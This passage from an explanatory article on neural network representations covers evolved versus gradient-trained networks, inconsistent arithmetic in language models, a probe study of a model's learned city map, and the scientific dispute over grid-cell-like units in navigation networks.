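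The experiment changed more than the search method, so it does not show that selection generally produces tidy networks and gradient descent untidy ones. Only the trained network had a fixed target. Picbreeder's visitors could also continue only from pictures whose altered copies looked interesting, which favoured networks that changed in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fixed target caused the disorder, and expect that evolutionary methods with such a target would often produce it too. Drawing one picture is also an easy task for a network of this size, so we would expect varied solutions under the contravariance principle.

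It is uncertain whether large language models have the same fault. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such errors can fade or disappear in larger models, but argue that the internal disorder might remain. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can match on all the usual inputs and still respond differently when someone intervenes in them.

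Park similarly found that a city model with an orderly representation can still fail to fit new facts into it. He added 100 imaginary cities in the Atlantic to a model that had learned all seven of his tasks, and trained it further on questions about them from two tasks at a time. When one of the tasks was measuring distances, the model tended to represent the new cities apart from its existing map. A linear probe trained on the old cities then misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much as when the further training left distances out.

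### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of several places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Starting in 2018, several groups trained networks to do path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements, and reported units with similar patterns. Brains and networks seemed to have converged on a solution to a navigation problem.

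Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. The grids depended on details such as the exact form of the position signal the network had to produce. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had chosen these details because they led to grids, without a good basis in biology.

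A group that included Yamins and Nayebi replied that mathematical theory can explain when grid cells appear and when they don't. If so, networks without grid cells are as informative as networks with them. But the group also conceded that path integration alone is not enough. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, had already reported that grid cells appear in navigation networks with the right training parameters. They also found grid-like behaviour in networks with no navigation task.

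*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, helps separate the causes. The earliest trained networks often had square grids instead of triangular ones. Objectives that reward only an efficient code for position produce triangular grids, but their axes point in different directions. Adding path integration aligns the axes. Animals have several sets of grids, each with its own spacing, but most such networks develop only one set unless researchers build in more. Path integration therefore seems to explain part of the pattern, and the need for an efficient code another part.

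Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism applies to other comparisons between networks and brains. Researchers who already know an animal's circuit can choose settings that reproduce it, even unintentionally. In evolution, nobody adjusted the squid's eye to make it more like a fish's. Wang and colleagues also knew the fly's wiring in advance, though they reported which of their choices mattered. Predictions about circuits that nobody has yet mapped would be a better test, and the Kempner Institute notes that the efficient-coding model of smell can make them.
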